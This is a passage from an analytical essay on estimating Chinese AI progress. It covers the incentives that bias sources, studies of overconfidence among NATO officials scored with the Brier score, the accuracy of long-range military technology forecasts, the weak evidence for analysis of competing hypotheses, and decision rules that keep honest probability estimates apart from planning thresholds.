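| Intelligence and testing agencies | Larger budgets, and no blame for a missed threat | Evidence that existing policy works |
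| The US government | Support for spending and for lighter regulation | Credit for keeping the lead |
| Chinese developers | Customers, investors and prestige | Fewer new American restrictions |

Examples from both columns appeared in the summer of 2026. President Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot" in the same month that his own cyber officials signed the Five Eyes warning. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* observes that people who describe a race often use it to justify more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. In an essay that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues instead that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down.

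Since these interests could bias estimates in either direction, an analyst can't correct an estimate just by knowing who made it. The analyst can do better by asking whether an outsider could repeat the measurement and by giving extra weight to results the source would have preferred not to find. One such result is CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests.

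### How well calibrated are the officials?

An analyst who avoids all of these mistakes can still be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested for overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending staff colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States, and in most groups over 90% took part. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgments in total. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

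When the officials gave statements a 90% chance of being true, the statements were true about 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Friedman scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Suppose an official says 90% about a series of events and 60% of them happen. The average score is

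0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

If the official had said 60% each time, the average would have been

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Somebody who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. The overconfident official knows that these events are more likely than not, but claims so much certainty that their score is worse than 0.25. In Friedman's study, 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.25, and the average score was 0.28.

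Officials were also too ready to agree with whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, and 244 of the questions showed the same bias. Officials asked to estimate the chance that China has a secret frontier project would therefore probably give too high a figure. Asking half of them to estimate the chance that it has none would reveal the bias.

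These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, whereas an official agency spends far longer on an estimate. The officials were even more overconfident on the few questions about the future, but those questions may have been harder. Studies of real intelligence work have reached different results. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident, and another of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, which started out overconfident and improved over time.

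He advises officials to treat their 90% estimates as closer to 60%. That is sensible for a hunch in a meeting, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts, which were already good, less accurate. An agency should therefore measure how accurate its past forecasts were before it adjusts new ones.

### Forecasts over twenty years

Military planners often need forecasts that look much further ahead than those for AI models, because a major weapon can take two decades to develop. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses. The average accuracy was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, cyber weapons and command systems scored 0.87, while those about guns,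 vehicles and protection scored 0.65.

This is much better than most people would expect, but the test was fairly generous. Kott and Perconti removed predictions that were too vague to judge, and they counted a technology as available if any country had a working, tested version. The prediction "A mortar round will be precision guided" counts as a success even if hardly any army uses such rounds. So they tested whether a capability would exist somewhere, not whether a particular rival would field it.

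An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts longer than ten years succeeded. Much of the difference may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A 1995 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2020 would succeed only if it arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If the technology arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail that test but pass Kott and Perconti's.

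Kott and Perconti also couldn't count the technologies that nobody predicted. They consider this perhaps the most serious limitation, and for intelligence it certainly is, because a government suffers most from the weapons it didn't predict. Their result supports using long-term forecasts to decide what research to watch much more than it supports claims that a rival will have a given system in a given year.

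### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Good evidence supports starting a forecast from a base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened before. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The difficulty is choosing which past data to use. For a Chinese model's lag, the forecaster could use all releases since 2023 or only the cyber results of 2026, and the two give different dates. Calculating both dates shows how much the forecast depends on that choice.

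Fixing a test in advance stops people from deciding afterwards that an awkward result doesn't matter. Before the laboratory results were known, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how various outcomes would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, they told 65 of the forecasters the results. Of those, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Anyone can compare these changes with the ones the forecasters predicted, but the study doesn't show that the new estimates are more accurate.

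Intelligence agencies have put more faith in a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to +2. The analyst adds up only the negative marks and favours the explanation whose total is closest to zero. Suppose one explanation fits four pieces of evidence very well but clashes badly with a fifth, for a total of −2. ACH ranks it below an explanation that has no evidence in its favour and clashes mildly with one piece, for a total of −1.

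Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, trained a randomly chosen half of 50 British intelligence analysts in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and let the others work as they liked. All the analysts estimated which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The group using ACH was slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, also assigned 50 analysts at random. They found mixed evidence that ACH reduces the tendency to favour one's first idea, and some signs that it increases error. The analysts trained in ACH had not followed all its steps.

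Defenders of ACH could fairly object that the tribe problem provided every probability needed to calculate the answer, whereas real analysts have incomplete reports and sources who may be lying. The analysts tested were also new to the job, averaging 14 months' experience. But the agencies adopted ACH without good evidence that it works, and these experiments didn't provide any. Listing several explanations still seems worthwhile because it counters the bias towards agreeing with a single one, but the scoring rule is not worth keeping.

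In the tribe experiment, two steps taken after the analysts had finished did help, together cutting the average error by 61%. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. If an analyst gives two rival explanations 60% and 50%, for example, the simplest adjustment is to subtract five points from each.

Pooling also worked in the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The pooled forecasts still didn't beat simple trend extension. Most of the superforecasters thought an early Olympiad gold was very unlikely, so their median probability was very low too.

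The value of independent teams is harder to judge, because no published experiment seems to have tested whether a second team makes national estimates more accurate. The members of Team B, the best-known attempt, all had similar leanings. Research that Friedman reviews suggests that groups with varied views can reduce individual biases and that like-minded groups can make them worse. A second team is therefore most likely to help if its members disagree with one another as well as with the first team.

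Training people with scores looks promising because it takes so little time. Friedman gave a random group of officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious. They took the survey straight afterwards, so the effect may fade, and 0.274 is still worse than the score they would have got by always answering 50%.

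Regular scoring would show whether the improvement lasts, but it takes many forecasts. If an analyst says 70% about events that happen 60% of the time, it takes roughly 80 resolved forecasts to clearly distinguish the error from luck. Nobody makes 80 independent forecasts a year about Chinese frontier models. An agency could fill the gap with short questions that resolve within weeks, such as the score of the next Chinese release on a named test. A good record on those questions wouldn't prove skill at longer-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to people's views on risks up to 2100.

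### Keeping the estimate apart from the planning case

An analyst who fears being blamed for a missed threat may still want to raise the number. A simple decision rule removes the need. Suppose preparing for an attack costs 1 unit, being caught unprepared costs 10, and preparation works completely. With a probability *p* of attack, doing nothing costs 10*p* on average, so preparing pays when

10*p* > 1, or *p* > 10%

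If the honest estimate of the probability of an attack is 15%, the government should use an attack as its planning case and prepare for it, while keeping the estimate at 15%. But if preparation would prevent only half the damage, its expected saving is 5*p* times its cost, where *p* is the probability of an attack. That exceeds the cost only when *p* is above 20%, so at 15% the government should look for a better or cheaper defence.

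Inflating a forecast probability is harmful because readers face different costs. The earlier forecast gave a 65% chance that a Chinese open-weight model able to take over a small network will be public by the end of March 2027. Suppose a company thinks such a model would create a 12% chance of a damaging attack on it, and ignores other attackers. Its risk is 0.65 × 12%, or 7.8%. If extra defences cost 1 unit and an attack would cost 10, the defences are worth buying only when the risk is above 10%, so the company shouldn't buy them. Had the analyst raised the 65% to 90% to be safe, the company would have calculated a risk of 10.8% and bought them. An electricity company that would lose 100 units should buy the same defences at any risk above 1%, so it should prepare under either forecast, and the inflated one would only have led the first company to buy defences that weren't worth their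 cost.

Very low estimates need a different kind of care. When officials in Friedman's survey gave statements a 10% chance of being true, 32% of them were true. If an official with no record of accurate forecasts puts the chance of an attack at 5%, a government with a 10% threshold shouldn't feel safe. Most of the survey's statements weren't about rare disasters, so it doesn't justify changing every 10% estimate to 32%. But correcting for an analyst's past errors is part of making the estimate, and it can lower the number as well as raise it, unlike a safety margin, which can only raise it.

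The expected loss from preparing also depends on the type of preparation. Installing security updates costs money but also helps against other attackers. Skipping safety tests to stay ahead of China could cause an accident, and it might lead Chinese developers to skip theirs. If these risks raise the expected loss of a response from 1 to 5, the probability needed to justify it rises from 10% to 50%. An estimate of 30% would then justify installing the updates but not skipping the tests, and an analyst who had rounded it up to 60% would have recommended both.
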